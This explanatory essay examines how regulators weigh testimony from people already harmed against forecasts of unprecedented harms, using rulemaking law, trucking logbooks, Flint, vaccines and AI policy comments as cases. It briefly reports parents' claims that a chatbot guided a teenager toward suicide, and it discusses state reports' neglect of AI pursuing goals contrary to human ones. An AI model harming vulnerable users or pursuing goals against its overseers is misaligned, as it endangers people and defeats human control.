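# Weighing Lived-Experience Testimony Against Forecasts of Harms Nobody Has Yet Experienced

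## Why are harms already suffered and harms only predicted hard to weigh together?

Governments regulate dangerous products and technologies using testimony from people who have been harmed and forecasts of future harm. For most hazards they have both. Road accidents, for example, leave behind grieving families and enough statistics to predict next year's toll quite well. But when nobody has yet experienced a danger, governments have only forecasts of it. A regulator may then hear from people hurt by a familiar harm and from people who predict a far larger one, and have enough staff and money to deal properly with only one of the two.

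*Lived-experience testimony* is a first-person account of a harm or situation, given as evidence by someone who went through it. *Launching the Lived Experience in Policymaking Guide* (2024), from the British government team Policy Lab, defines lived experience itself as "knowledge acquired through direct, first-hand and personal experience". A *forecast* is a stated judgment about whether something will happen, ideally with a probability and a date. An *unprecedented harm* is a harm of a kind or size that has never occurred, so it has no victims and no direct frequency record. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would be unprecedented because of its size, even though the world has had many pandemics.

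### Two witnesses before one committee

Suppose two honest and competent witnesses each ask a committee of legislators for a rule on the same industry. One is a parent who describes how one of the industry's products injured her child, including the date, what the child was doing, the operation, and what the child can no longer do. The other is a forecaster who estimates a 2% chance that the industry's technology will cause mass casualties within ten years.

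The most obvious difference is that the injury has already happened, so the committee can take it as a fact and argue about its cause. It cannot do that with the catastrophe, which has not happened and, by the forecaster's own estimate, has a 98% chance of not happening within the ten years.

The parent and the forecaster also differ in how far anyone can cross-examine them about the event. A questioner can ask the parent where she was standing and whether she had read the instructions, and can compare her answers with the surgeon's notes. The forecaster's event hasn't happened, so a questioner can examine only the data, the reasoning and the forecaster's record on earlier predictions, though these can reveal a good deal. In practice, a hearing may not test either witness very hard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), most US Senate committees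 rarely put witnesses under oath at legislative hearings, and some limit each senator to five minutes per witness until every senator present has had a turn.

Testimony and forecasts also differ in how many people they cover. The parent speaks about one child, and perhaps by extension about others who use the same product, while the forecaster speaks about many people whom nobody can name.

The last difference is the probability. Suppose "mass casualties" means 100,000 deaths. A 2% chance of that over the decade gives an expected toll of 2,000 deaths, the same as for a product that kills 200 people a year. Yet few people would call the two hazards equivalent, because the product will almost certainly kill about 2,000 people, while the catastrophe will either kill 100,000 or not happen at all.

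The tie also depends on the 2% estimate. If the true figure is 0.2%, the expected toll drops to 200, and if it is 20%, the toll rises to 20,000. Waiting ten years would do little to settle which figure is right, because a quiet decade is likely under all three. Its probability is 99.8% on the lowest figure, 98% on the middle one and 80% on the highest. The parent's evidence lacks a number as well, because one injury does not show how common such injuries are, but somebody can find that out by counting cases at hospitals.

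Testimony and forecasts therefore differ in degree. When the parent of an injured child asks for a new rule, they are predicting that other children will get hurt without it, since no rule can undo the injury. CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* describes parents in that position, who say that a chatbot guided their 16-year-old towards suicide. Forecasters, in turn, usually draw on harms that have already happened. Anyone estimating the chance of an unprecedented epidemic will rely on the smaller epidemics that people lived through. A plant worker who has seen a safety valve fail twice, and expects the next failure to be worse, is also making a forecast from experience.

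### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight gave the classic reason for treating the forecaster's 2% differently from the similar-looking figures an insurer uses. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot.

Motor insurance is a case of risk. The insurer doesn't know which drivers will crash this winter, but it can set a premium from years of claims by similar drivers. A homeowner who learns that the house next door has sold faces uncertainty in Knight's sense. The buyer may be a quiet couple, a drummer, or a landlord who lets rooms to students. The homeowner can list these possibilities but has no record of how often each occurs.

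*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which informed people cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, or on the model used to estimate them. Two parents may face it when choosing a school for a six-year-old with the jobs of thirty years from now in mind. One expects machines to do most office jobs, while the other expects new jobs to replace the old ones, as they have before. They disagree about how the labour market works, not just about the odds of the same outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, defines the term more broadly to include disagreement about how to value the outcomes. For example, the same parents might differ over whether a well-paid job matters more than an interesting one.

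Usage of these terms varies. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate science, grouped "Knightian" and "deep" uncertainty together, for cases where the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are imprecise. Many statisticians would reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, because they define probability as a degree of belief, which anyone prepared to bet or regulate has. This view has some merit, because a regulator who hears the 2% forecast and does nothing has acted as though the danger were small or the remedy too expensive, even if nobody wrote down a number.

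The objection doesn't remove the difference in how errors come to light. An insurer who has misjudged the winter's crashes knows it by spring, but the forecaster may never know. Putting a number on an unprecedented harm therefore doesn't turn it into a risk of the insurer's kind. The number is a measure of how strongly a particular person believes something, for reasons that may be good or bad. If two equally competent colleagues put the same catastrophe at 0.01% and at 30%, and no argument brings them closer, the committee faces deep uncertainty however exact each figure looks. The harm the parent describes may or may not be a risk in this sense either. It is one if hospitals have recorded such injuries for decades, but it may not be if it comes from a product that went on sale last month.

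### How a rule is made

What both witnesses want is a binding rule, and in technical fields that often comes from an agency. *Rulemaking* is the process by which an agency writes binding rules under powers given by a legislature. In the United States it runs roughly as follows, in the account of the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026):

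1. Congress passes a statute that gives an agency authority over some matter, often because the agency has technical expertise. The more precise the statute, the less room the agency has to set policy of its own.
2. The agency drafts a proposal. If the proposal is "significant", it goes first to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews rules for the White House. Economically significant rules need a cost-benefit analysis too.
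3. The agency publishes the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and takes comments, typically for at least 30 days.
4. After reviewing the comments and making any changes, the agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Most rules take effect no sooner than 30 days later.
5. People whom the rule aggrieves can usually go to court, which may throw the rule out if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers, violated the constitution or skipped a required procedure. Congress can also overturn a rule by passing a joint resolution.

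In the middle of this sequence, which lawyers call *notice and comment*, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone and answers the significant ones. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), the 1946 statute that governs the procedure, lets interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments", so it admits the parent's account and the forecaster's estimate on equal terms.

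The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider the comments they receive, but the duty to reply came from the courts. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces how judges for decades treated silence on an important comment as a sign of arbitrary decision-making, until the Supreme Court said in 2015 that the Act itself requires agencies to reply to significant comments. An agency therefore runs a legal risk if it ignores a serious forecast or a serious account of injury.

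The Act lets agencies put off comment until after a rule is issued if they have "good cause", meaning that prior comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 116 major rules that agencies issued this way between 2013 and 2025 and found that they cited good cause for about 71% of them. They still asked for comments afterwards in nearly every case. GAO's examples of good cause are natural disasters and public health emergencies, which are harms that have already begun.

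Notice and comment is one *public-input channel*, meaning a formal route by which the public informs rule-makers. The committee hearing with the two witnesses is another, and it carries much weaker obligations. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) explains that a hearing exists to gather information for the committee. It may take place before anyone has written a bill. The committee need not base legislation on what it heard or move a bill forward, so the parent and the forecaster may both get no answer.

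Agencies can also ask for the public's views before they propose anything. *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018), from ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, describes two ways to do this. An agency generally issues a *request for information* when it is still deciding whether to act, and an *advance notice of proposed rulemaking* when it has some tentative options and wants help choosing. ACUS recommends that agencies explain how the replies shaped any later proposal, though this isn't a legal duty like the one that applies to comments on a proposed rule.

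These early stages may matter more than the formal one. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue in *Democratizing Rule Development* that agencies make many of their most important decisions before they publish a proposal, when they are also most open to alternatives. People worried about a danger on no agency's agenda have no proposal to comment on, but Section 553 gives them the right to petition an agency for a new rule.

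When a statute requires an agency to make a rule "on the record" after a hearing, section 556 of the Administrative Procedure Act, in the National Archives text, entitles a party to as much cross-examination as "a full and true disclosure of the facts" requires. Most federal rules are made without such a hearing.

### Why the law asks for comment

GAO gives the usual reasons for public comment: it produces better rules, treats the people affected fairly and keeps the agency politically accountable. The Supreme Court mentioned the first two in a 2019 case that Levin cites, saying that comment gives affected parties fair warning and a chance to be heard, and gives the agency an opportunity to avoid errors.

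If the reason for hearing witnesses is the information they offer, neither the parent nor the forecaster has the stronger claim. The parent may know how children handle the product, and the forecaster may know of a failure that no user has yet met. If the reason is fairness, the parent's claim is stronger. She can show that the harm reached her family, and a manufacturer can show that the rule would cost it money, so each has a recognisable claim to a hearing. The people who would die in the forecaster's catastrophe could be anyone, including people not yet born, and nobody has appointed the forecaster to speak for them. Rossi and Stack (2023), in *Representative Rulemaking*, argue that the basic reasons for inviting comment depend on some representation of those affected. They are concerned with citizens and public interest groups who are missing from rulemakings that industry dominates.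 An agency could look for those people, but it cannot look for the victims of something that has not occurred.

Accountability requires an agency to give both witnesses its reasons, but not to decide by counting comments. Sally Katzen, who once ran the White House office that reviews rules, accepts in The Regulatory Review's *Public Input in Rulemaking* that rulemaking is not a plebiscite. She still wants agencies to read the postcards and form letters, because a rule can fail if its intended beneficiaries reject it. She gives the example of an American requirement that linked a car's ignition to its seat belts. The public quickly rejected it, and Congress soon did too.

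### Three questions that debates run together

Much of the disagreement over how to weigh testimony against forecasts comes from confusing the questions of what is true, what to do given what people know, and who has the right to decide.

A committee member who tells the forecaster "That's just a guess" may mean that the 2% has no sound basis, that it is sound but too low to justify burdening an industry, or that unelected forecasters should not set the country's priorities. Better evidence would answer only the first objection. "That's just one case", said to the parent, is also ambiguous. The member may doubt that the product caused the injury, believe that the product does more good than harm, or think that suffering, however real, does not entitle a person to write the law.

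People who defend the witnesses confuse questions of fact with questions of value just as easily. Someone's experience of an injury is a good reason to believe their account of what it was like, but a weaker reason to adopt the remedy they prefer. Skill at forecasting is a reason to take the 2% seriously, but it gives forecasters no special insight into how much money or freedom other people should give up to bring the 2% down to 1%. RAND's broad definition of deep uncertainty covers both kinds of question, because it includes disagreement about how to value outcomes, which can persist even when people agree on all the facts.

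Who has the right to decide is another separate question. In rulemaking, the law gives that right to the agency, within the powers granted by its statute. The Congressional Research Service reports a common criticism of this arrangement, that the officials who write rules are less directly accountable to voters than members of Congress are. This criticism would still need an answer even if an agency got every injury count and probability right.

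## What can people who have suffered a harm tell a regulator?

The parent at the committee hearing can describe one child's injury in detail, but it isn't obvious whether officials should treat the description as evidence or only as a reason to look for some. Farina, Epstein and colleagues (2012), in *Knowledge in the People*, argue that it is evidence. In their view, agencies undervalue *situated knowledge*, which is what people know about particular circumstances from living or working in them.

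The argument grew out of Regulation Room, a website the researchers ran at Cornell Law School. They posted live proposals, mainly from the US Department of Transportation, with plain-language explanations, and trained moderators guided the discussion. Depending on the rule, between 64% and 98% of commenters had never taken part in a federal rulemaking. One proposal would have made truck drivers replace their handwritten logs of driving and resting time with electronic recorders. Another dealt with airline websites and airport check-in kiosks that disabled travellers could not use.

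The moderators kept asking for reasons and data, and sometimes got them. The owner of a one-truck company calculated that paper logs cost about $120 over ten years and the recorder would cost $7,850. Most people told stories instead. One commenter objected that truck drivers were "not statisticians", and that much of what they stood to lose was quality of life, which safety statistics would not show.

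### Four kinds of first-person account

Farina and colleagues sorted the stories into four types. *Accounts of complexity* show disagreement within a group that an agency may assume has a single interest. For example, disability organisations strongly supported accessible kiosks, but a visually impaired traveller feared that more kiosks would mean fewer ticket agents. The traveller relied on a ticket agent to call someone to help with security and the walk to the gate. In trucking, the owner of an eight-truck firm explained that big fleets could absorb the cost of recorders, while small firms had little say over the rates they charged.

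*Accounts of contributory context* describe other causes of the problem the agency wants to solve. The department hoped that recorders would keep tired drivers from exceeding their legal hours. Drivers replied that warehouses were largely to blame. One had waited 13 hours at a loading dock, unable to sleep because the truck shook whenever a forklift loaded a pallet. The driver then had ten hours to reach the delivery site. The proposal did not discuss shippers' behavior, which the agency mostly had no power to regulate.

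*Accounts of unintended consequences* describe effects the agency did not want. A driver who posted as virgil tatro, and who had used electronic logs, ran out of hours in bad weather and had to park 16 miles from home. Another predicted that drivers racing an exact clock would drive more aggressively.

In *reframing accounts*, people dispute what the issue is. The department saw mainly a question of safety and cost, but several drivers felt that the government was treating them as suspects. One compared the recorder to the ankle bracelet of someone under house arrest. An agency that counts only dollars and crashes will miss this objection, although American executive agencies are supposed to consider harms they cannot quantify.

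### Hayek's dispersed knowledge

Farina and colleagues draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek to explain why such stories might contain something that officials lack. In a 1945 essay against central economic planning, Hayek argued that planners can gather statistics but not "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among millions of people, keeps changing and is often hard to put into words. Markets work around this problem through prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know which mine has closed.

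Farina and colleagues apply the idea to the logbook rule. They write that the department could know exactly what recorders cost and what share of crashes fatigue causes, and still not foresee how more than eight million drivers would react.

But a comment page has nothing like a price to combine what people know into one figure. Commenters can also exaggerate at no expense, whereas a manufacturer who overstates its need for tin has to pay for the surplus. Farina and colleagues accept that officials would have to judge how typical each account is. They suggest asking whether a story is consistent, whether it fits what officials already know, and whether other commenters confirm it. They claim only that experts simplify and need people who can tell them what they have left out, not that lay knowledge is better than expert knowledge.

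### What the truckers predicted and what happened

Some of the truckers' comments were forecasts, and researchers have been able to check a few of them because a version of the rule later took effect. FMCSA, the federal trucking regulator, published the official forecast in its final rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015). It expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year. It estimated yearly benefits of roughly $3 billion, against costs of about $1.8 billion. About $2.4 billion of the benefits came from reduced paperwork and less than $0.6 billion from fewer crashes.

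FMCSA had some evidence that the devices would improve safety. Before the mandate, the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported on a study of 11 carriers in which trucks with electronic logs had an 11.7% lower crash rate. But the sample leaned towards large fleets, and companies that choose the devices early may be more careful anyway. Werner Enterprises, a large carrier that had used paperless logs since 1998 and supported the mandate, told the department it had never claimed that the logs significantly reduced accidents.

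Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2019), in *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, used millions of driver inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. When the mandate began in December 2017, many small carriers had to install devices for the first time, while many large carriers already had them. The researchers compared the change in each group. A bad winter or a rise in traffic would affect both, so subtracting the large carriers' change from the small carriers' change should leave the effect of the mandate.

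The University of Arkansas' research summary, *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, reports that after the mandate, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the limits on working hours but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. The Trucker reported that crashes rose by 11.6% among independent owner-operators and by 9% among carriers with two to 20 trucks. The researchers, Scott and colleagues, concluded more cautiously that crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to large carriers and may have increased.

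This fits the drivers' prediction about racing the clock better than it fits the regulator's forecast, but it isn't conclusive. The data cover less than nine months under the mandate, and anything else that put pressure on small carriers in 2018 would look like an effect of the devices. Elking (2022), a separate before-and-after comparison, found that the mandate had failed to reduce road deaths. The Department of Transportation told Congress that it could not isolate the effect on safety, because the hours rules had since changed and pandemic exemptions and a new drug-testing database had been introduced. It did report, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*, that the share of driver inspections with an hours violation fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to about 0.77% four years later.

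Other claims the drivers made were less well supported. One owner-operator wrote that people who own their trucks are probably the safest drivers on the road, but the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite substantial evidence that larger carriers comply better with safety rules. Another commenter wrote that driver fatigue was not a real problem. *Large trucks*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, says fatigue's share of truck crashes is uncertain but cites a national study in which drivers with hours or logbook violations were more likely to have triggered the crash. One small company predicted that the country would come to a stop, but it did not.

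The truckers were most convincing when they explained, from their own work, how someone paid by the mile responds to fixed hours. They were less convincing about how their own group compared with others and about the economy as a whole. FMCSA has since returned to their complaint about inflexibility. Its *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026) describes two pilot programmes to study whether drivers are safer with more control over their schedules.

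### From one driver's story to a number

The driver who had to park 16 miles from home also wrote that a dispatcher woke him at 2:30 in the morning and told him to get going, after seeing on an electronic system that his truck had been still for ten hours. If he is telling the truth, his account proves that this happens and gives a good idea of how it feels. It also shows how a rest rule works in practice, since ten hours in a parked truck need not mean ten hours of sleep. But one driver cannot say how many other drivers are woken this way, whether the device or just an impatient employer is to blame, or whether drivers who write comments resemble those who don't.

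The courts forced FMCSA to look into these questions. In 2010 it had issued a narrower rule that required recorders for carriers with a poor record on working hours. Three drivers and an association of owner-operators sued, and the Seventh Circuit threw out the rule in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA* (2011) because Congress had told the agency to ensure that nobody used such devices to harass drivers, and the agency had not addressed harassment. Transport Topics' *Court Rejects EOBR Rule* quotes the court as saying that the agency needed to consider what kinds of harassment already exist and how often they happen.

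FMCSA's *Attitudes of Truck Drivers and Carriers* (2014) reports the survey that followed, in which interviewers questioned 628 drivers at truck stops. Of those with electronic logs, 37% said that their company interrupted their off-duty time at an inappropriate hour at least once a month, compared with 23% of those with paper logs. Fewer drivers called this harassment, and only 2% reported harassment that they blamed on the device's logging function. The researchers concluded that harassment was rare and that drivers with electronic logs did not consistently suffer more of it.

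These figures can be read either way. The researchers made 28 comparisons between the two groups and found four significant differences, when chance alone would produce one or two at the usual threshold. Two of the four favoured drivers with electronic logs, who were more likely to get paid for customer delays and to have managers ask customers for realistic schedules. But the gap in interruptions matches what the commenters had described. FMCSA's 2015 rule banned harassment and required a mute function so that messages would not disturb a driver in the sleeper berth.

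The survey also suggests that the commenters were not typical. Nearly everyone who discussed the recorders on Regulation Room opposed them, but the drivers at the truck stops generally liked being rid of paper logs, though some doubted that the recorders made roads safer.

### Who gets believed

Officials can also misjudge testimony because of who is giving it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give someone's word less credibility than it deserves. Her example is the trial of Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where the jurors cannot bring themselves to believe a black man over a white woman, whatever the evidence.

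*Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when a society lacks the concepts some people need to understand their own experience, because people like them have had little part in shaping its shared concepts. Fricker describes Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly groped her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefit, she could not name an acceptable reason for leaving, and the office turned her down. The term "sexual harassment" came out of meetings that she and other women held afterwards. A regulator can cause a similar problem if its complaint form has a fixed list of categories, because an injury that fits none of them may be filed under "other".

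Gaile Pohlhaus and Kristie Dotson have argued that Fricker blames hearers too little, because marginalised groups often do have words for what happens to them and more powerful people decline to learn them. Fricker asks hearers to match credibility to the evidence, so officials need not believe everyone. A hearer who doubts a witness because of a financial interest or a record of mistakes commits no injustice. The difficulty is applying the same doubt to everybody. Farina and colleagues point out that large trucking companies also filled their comments with stories about their own experience, and that these were no less self-interested than the drivers' stories, though the self-interest was better disguised.

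Standpoint theorists, among them Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and Patricia Hill Collins, go further than Fricker. They hold that people in a subordinate position can have better access to some facts than those above them. A cleaner has to understand office workers' habits, while the office workers can do their jobs without understanding the cleaner's habits. In most versions of the theory, this advantage isn't automatic. People achieve a standpoint by comparing experiences and working out what causes them, as Wood and the other women did.

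The most common objection is that no group has a single standpoint. For example, the traveller who wanted ticket agents and the organisations that wanted kiosks both spoke from experience of disability. A second objection is that the theory needs a neutral measure to show that one position is better than another, but seems to deny that one exists by holding that everyone sees the world from a limited position. Critics add that disadvantage can also leave people knowing less, by depriving them of education, time or access to documents. Alison Wylie, a philosopher of science, has defended a modest version of the theory that withstands most of these objections. She argues that social position gives some people an advantage on particular questions, and that only investigation can show whether it does in a given case. This justifies asking the cleaner, but does not settle in advance who is right.

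### Sheep farmers and Flint's water

The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after rain brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Government scientists expected the contamination to fade quickly, and in June ministers banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected area for three weeks. The scientists had relied on research about clay soils, which bind caesium. Plants could still absorb it from the acid peat of the hills, so sheep kept eating it. The restriction became indefinite, and the last controls on British farms ended only in 2012.

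The farmers knew about sheep, though they had no special knowledge of caesium. When officials advised them to move flocks to cleaner valley grass, they replied that there was too little of it and that they needed it for winter feed. When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether a clay mineral would reduce contamination, farmers warned that animals used to open hillsides would lose condition in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the trial. Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, which had a serious fire in 1957. Officials at first insisted that it came from Chernobyl. According to Wynne, they later conceded that about half came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire, so the farmers were right to doubt the official account even though they could not prove their own.

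In *The Value of Words*, Epstein, Heidt and Farina (2014) borrow the phrase "experts without formal qualifications" from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans. The phrase suits these farmers, who deserved a hearing on grazing because they had spent their lives at it. It also implies a limit, since their experience with grazing isn't a reason to defer to the public on every technical matter.

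In April 2014, officials under a state-appointed emergency manager switched the water supply of Flint, Michigan, to the Flint River and did not treat the water to stop it corroding the pipes. Residents soon complained of rashes and brown, foul-smelling water. Officials assured them it was safe. LeeAnne Walters, whose children had fallen ill, got the city to test her tap water in early 2015. The tests found 104 and then 397 parts of lead per billion, compared with a federal threshold for action of 15. Officials blamed the plumbing in her house, although it was plastic.

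Walters then contacted Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, and residents collected water samples from more than 250 homes for his team. The paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha compared blood tests from before and after the switch and found that the share of young children with elevated lead had risen from 2.4% to 4.9%. The city returned to its old supply in October 2015. A task force appointed by the governor later called the crisis a case of environmental injustice. The officials' treatment of residents in a poor, majority-black city looks much like what Fricker describes.

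The residents were right that something was wrong and that the switch had caused it, but they could not have identified the worst of it by looking. Lead has no colour or taste, and the brown in the water was mostly iron. A single household also could not have linked the water to an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease that killed at least 12 people in the area.

### Vaccines and autism

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with developmental disorders. The parents of eight of them linked the first symptoms to the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, and the journalist Brian Deer showed that Wakefield had misrepresented the cases. But thousands of other parents, who had nothing to do with Wakefield's conduct, gave similar accounts, some of them before the US Congress. They described children who had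 been talking and smiling and who lost their words after the injection.

Parents' accounts of vaccines causing their children's autism would have done well on the tests that Farina and colleagues propose. The accounts were consistent, they seemed plausible to people who knew that vaccines can have side effects, and many families confirmed them. The parents were also reliable about what they had seen, since some autistic children do lose speech in their second year, but they were wrong that vaccines were the cause.

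Children usually get the MMR vaccine early in their second year, which is also when many parents first notice signs of autism. Suppose that 600,000 children get the injection, that 1% of them are autistic, and that the parents of half of those first notice signs at some random point in the second year. Even if the vaccine does not cause autism, about 115 of those 3,000 families will first notice signs within two weeks after the injection, and each will have a vivid story. Memory adds to the number of such stories. Nick Andrews and colleagues found in 2002 that parents whose children were diagnosed after the publicity about the vaccine were more likely to recall symptoms starting shortly after the injection than parents of similar children diagnosed earlier.

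Detecting this kind of coincidence requires comparing vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones, which parents can't do from their own experience. Anders Hviid and colleagues made this comparison in 2019 using the records of 657,461 Danish children. Autism was about 7% less common among the vaccinated children, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Officials should not ignore parents who suspect a vaccine of causing harm. In 1999 the American reporting system received 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants who had taken a new rotavirus vaccine. Health officials suspended its use, further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The first reports were no better as proof than the reports about autism. In both cases, researchers had to compare the affected children with other children to find out whether the vaccine was responsible.

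### Can anyone judge a harm they have not been through?

Even someone who mistakes the cause of an injury knows what the injury is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) can make it seem that only people who have had the injury can know this. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and that some also change what they care about. Having a first child may do both. Someone deciding whether to have one is supposed to compare how good each future would be for them, but they cannot know what parenthood would be like or what they would value as a parent. Paul concludes that they therefore cannot make the choice rationally in the usual way.

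Paul is writing about people who choose their own futures. She objects to relying on other people's reports partly because someone who does so is no longer living by their own values. A regulator is choosing for others, so it has no such reason to disregard what they say. Her argument doesn't imply, as it may seem to, that nobody can say how bad an injury is without having had it, or that nobody at all can say how bad an unprecedented harm would be. Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, replies that people can be uncertain about values just as they are about facts. A regulator that cannot decide whether a year with some new condition is worth 0.2 or 0.6 of a healthy year can use the average, or check whether its decision would differ between the two figures.

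Paul's argument gives regulators a reason to distrust their imagination. In a 1999 study, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger found that 54% of people with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, which most outsiders would not expect. This may be partly because people adapt and partly because they come to want different things. If so, it is unclear whether a safety rule should use the judgment of people who have the disability or of people who might acquire it, and regulators cannot settle that from testimony.

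Testimony from people who have suffered a harm can inform a regulator about most unprecedented harms, because most are new only in scale. Nobody has lived through a pandemic that killed half of humanity, but many people have been bereaved, gone hungry or watched a hospital run out of beds, and they can describe what it was like. A regulator can reasonably assume that these things would be no easier to bear if they happened to everyone at once. Testimony is less informative when the harm is also new in kind. If a catastrophe permanently ended self-government, for instance, survivors of past dictatorships could describe living without it, but they could not say what it would be like to know that nobody would ever get it back.

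## Do public comments and hearings favour harms already suffered?

Only existing harms have victims who can testify, so a government that listens to the public might hear mostly about those harms and then regulate them. But people might write to the government about something other than harms they have suffered, or they might describe those harms without changing what the government does.

### What people send in

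In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, its statement of AI policy, and received 10,068 submissions. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, attributes 9,313 of them, about 93%, to individuals. About 95% of these individual submissions concerned AI and copyright, and many focused on the effects on artists. The institute used AI to extract recommendations from all the submissions, so its figures depend partly on how well the software sorted them. The main result is probably correct, because IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also analysed the submissions and found that nearly all the individuals raised copyright.

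*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to label every submission by type of sender and by outlook. In a trial against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the two models gave the same sender label in roughly 99% of cases and the same outlook label in roughly 85%. The outlook label "Safety Advocate" was for people who prioritise long-term and catastrophic risks. Carvão and colleagues describe these advocates as a small coalition whose most vocal member was the AI company Anthropic. They instructed the model to prefer the label "Public Interest AI" for comments about rights, consent or fairness to creators, so the size of each group partly reflects how they defined it.

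The analyses differ on how much of this material was useful. IFP judged more than 90% of the individual submissions to be extremely short and non-substantive. Carvão and colleagues discarded only 485 submissions, under 5% of the total, as unserious, off-topic or too vague. The gap probably comes from different definitions of substance. An illustrator's two angry sentences about companies training models on her drawings could count as substantive if an opinion about AI policy is enough, but not if a submission has to propose a policy.

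It's also unclear how many of these people were reporting harms they had already suffered. The illustrator's drawings may already be in the training data, but if she writes that she will soon lose her commissions, she is making a forecast. Carvão and colleagues found many such fears, including fears of job loss and environmental damage. None of the three analyses separated losses people had suffered from losses they expected. Still, a dispute already under way attracted far more individual submissions than any unprecedented harm did.

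Organisations wrote about a wider range of subjects. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 of their submissions, and 605 of these dealt with gathering evidence about AI's risks. These included standard tests of advanced models and government plans for how to respond as the evidence changed. Forecasts of severe harm therefore reached the White House mainly through professionals.

The pattern in other fields is similar, except that individuals' comments often contain little experience. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, analysed all 88,925 comments on five American climate and energy rules. In earlier work on such rules, they had found that 98% of comments came from individuals and that the vast majority of these were identical copies from organised campaigns. First-person accounts were rare. One came from someone who had commuted by bicycle for more than 40 years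 in five metropolitan areas and described how it had affected their health and finances. Holm and Goodwin searched for technical terms, which is a better way to find expert arguments than personal stories, but copies of the same letter add no new experiences. The truckers on Regulation Room told more stories, but they had moderators to prompt them.

In *Public Pressure*, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord examines millions of public comments from 2005 to 2020 and finds that 100 advocacy organisations mobilised more than 80% of them. Most of these organisations were public interest groups, and fake grassroots campaigns run for private interests were rare. Commenters mostly supported draft rules under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump, which matches the politics of the groups that recruited them. The number of comments on a subject therefore reflects the priorities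 of a few large organisations more than the number of people a harm has affected. Groups worried about a future catastrophe can also run campaigns, and environmental groups have run many about harms that lie largely in the future.

### Who gets invited

Unlike public comments, hearings take testimony from witnesses chosen by a committee. In July 2023 a US Senate subcommittee heard from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about harms that had not yet occurred, including AI helping people make biological weapons. In September 2025 another Senate subcommittee heard from parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths or self-harm. These examples show that committees can hear from both kinds of witness, but two hearings are too few to establish how often each kind appears.

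*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from the American states. By the time of the paper, 31 states had set up committees to study AI and 18 of these had published reports, most of them in 2024. The paper records every risk that each report mentioned, however briefly, and compares the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 research documents.

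None of the 18 reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that 48% of the research documents mention. About three reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, compared with 57% of the documents. (The paper gives this share of reports as 13% in its text and 16% in a table, but only 16% fits a whole number of reports.) By contrast, half of the reports mentioned AI systems that work less well for some groups of people, compared with 17% of the documents.

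Chance probably doesn't explain why none of the 18 committees mentioned the risk. If each had been as likely to mention it as the research documents were, the probability of all 18 omitting it would be less than one in 100,000. The comparison itself is more questionable because, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, it sets general policy reports against literature selected for cataloguing risks. The writer of a catalogue tries to include everything that might go wrong, whereas a state committee may leave out a danger because it thinks the federal government should deal with it.

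Comparing risks within the state reports avoids this problem. Of these reports, 61% discussed discrimination or toxic content and 44% discussed fraud and manipulation, so familiar harms got more attention than AI with goals of its own. But the committees neglected some harms that had already begun. Only 16% of their reports mentioned environmental damage, compared with 38% of the research documents, and in most sectors the reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks.

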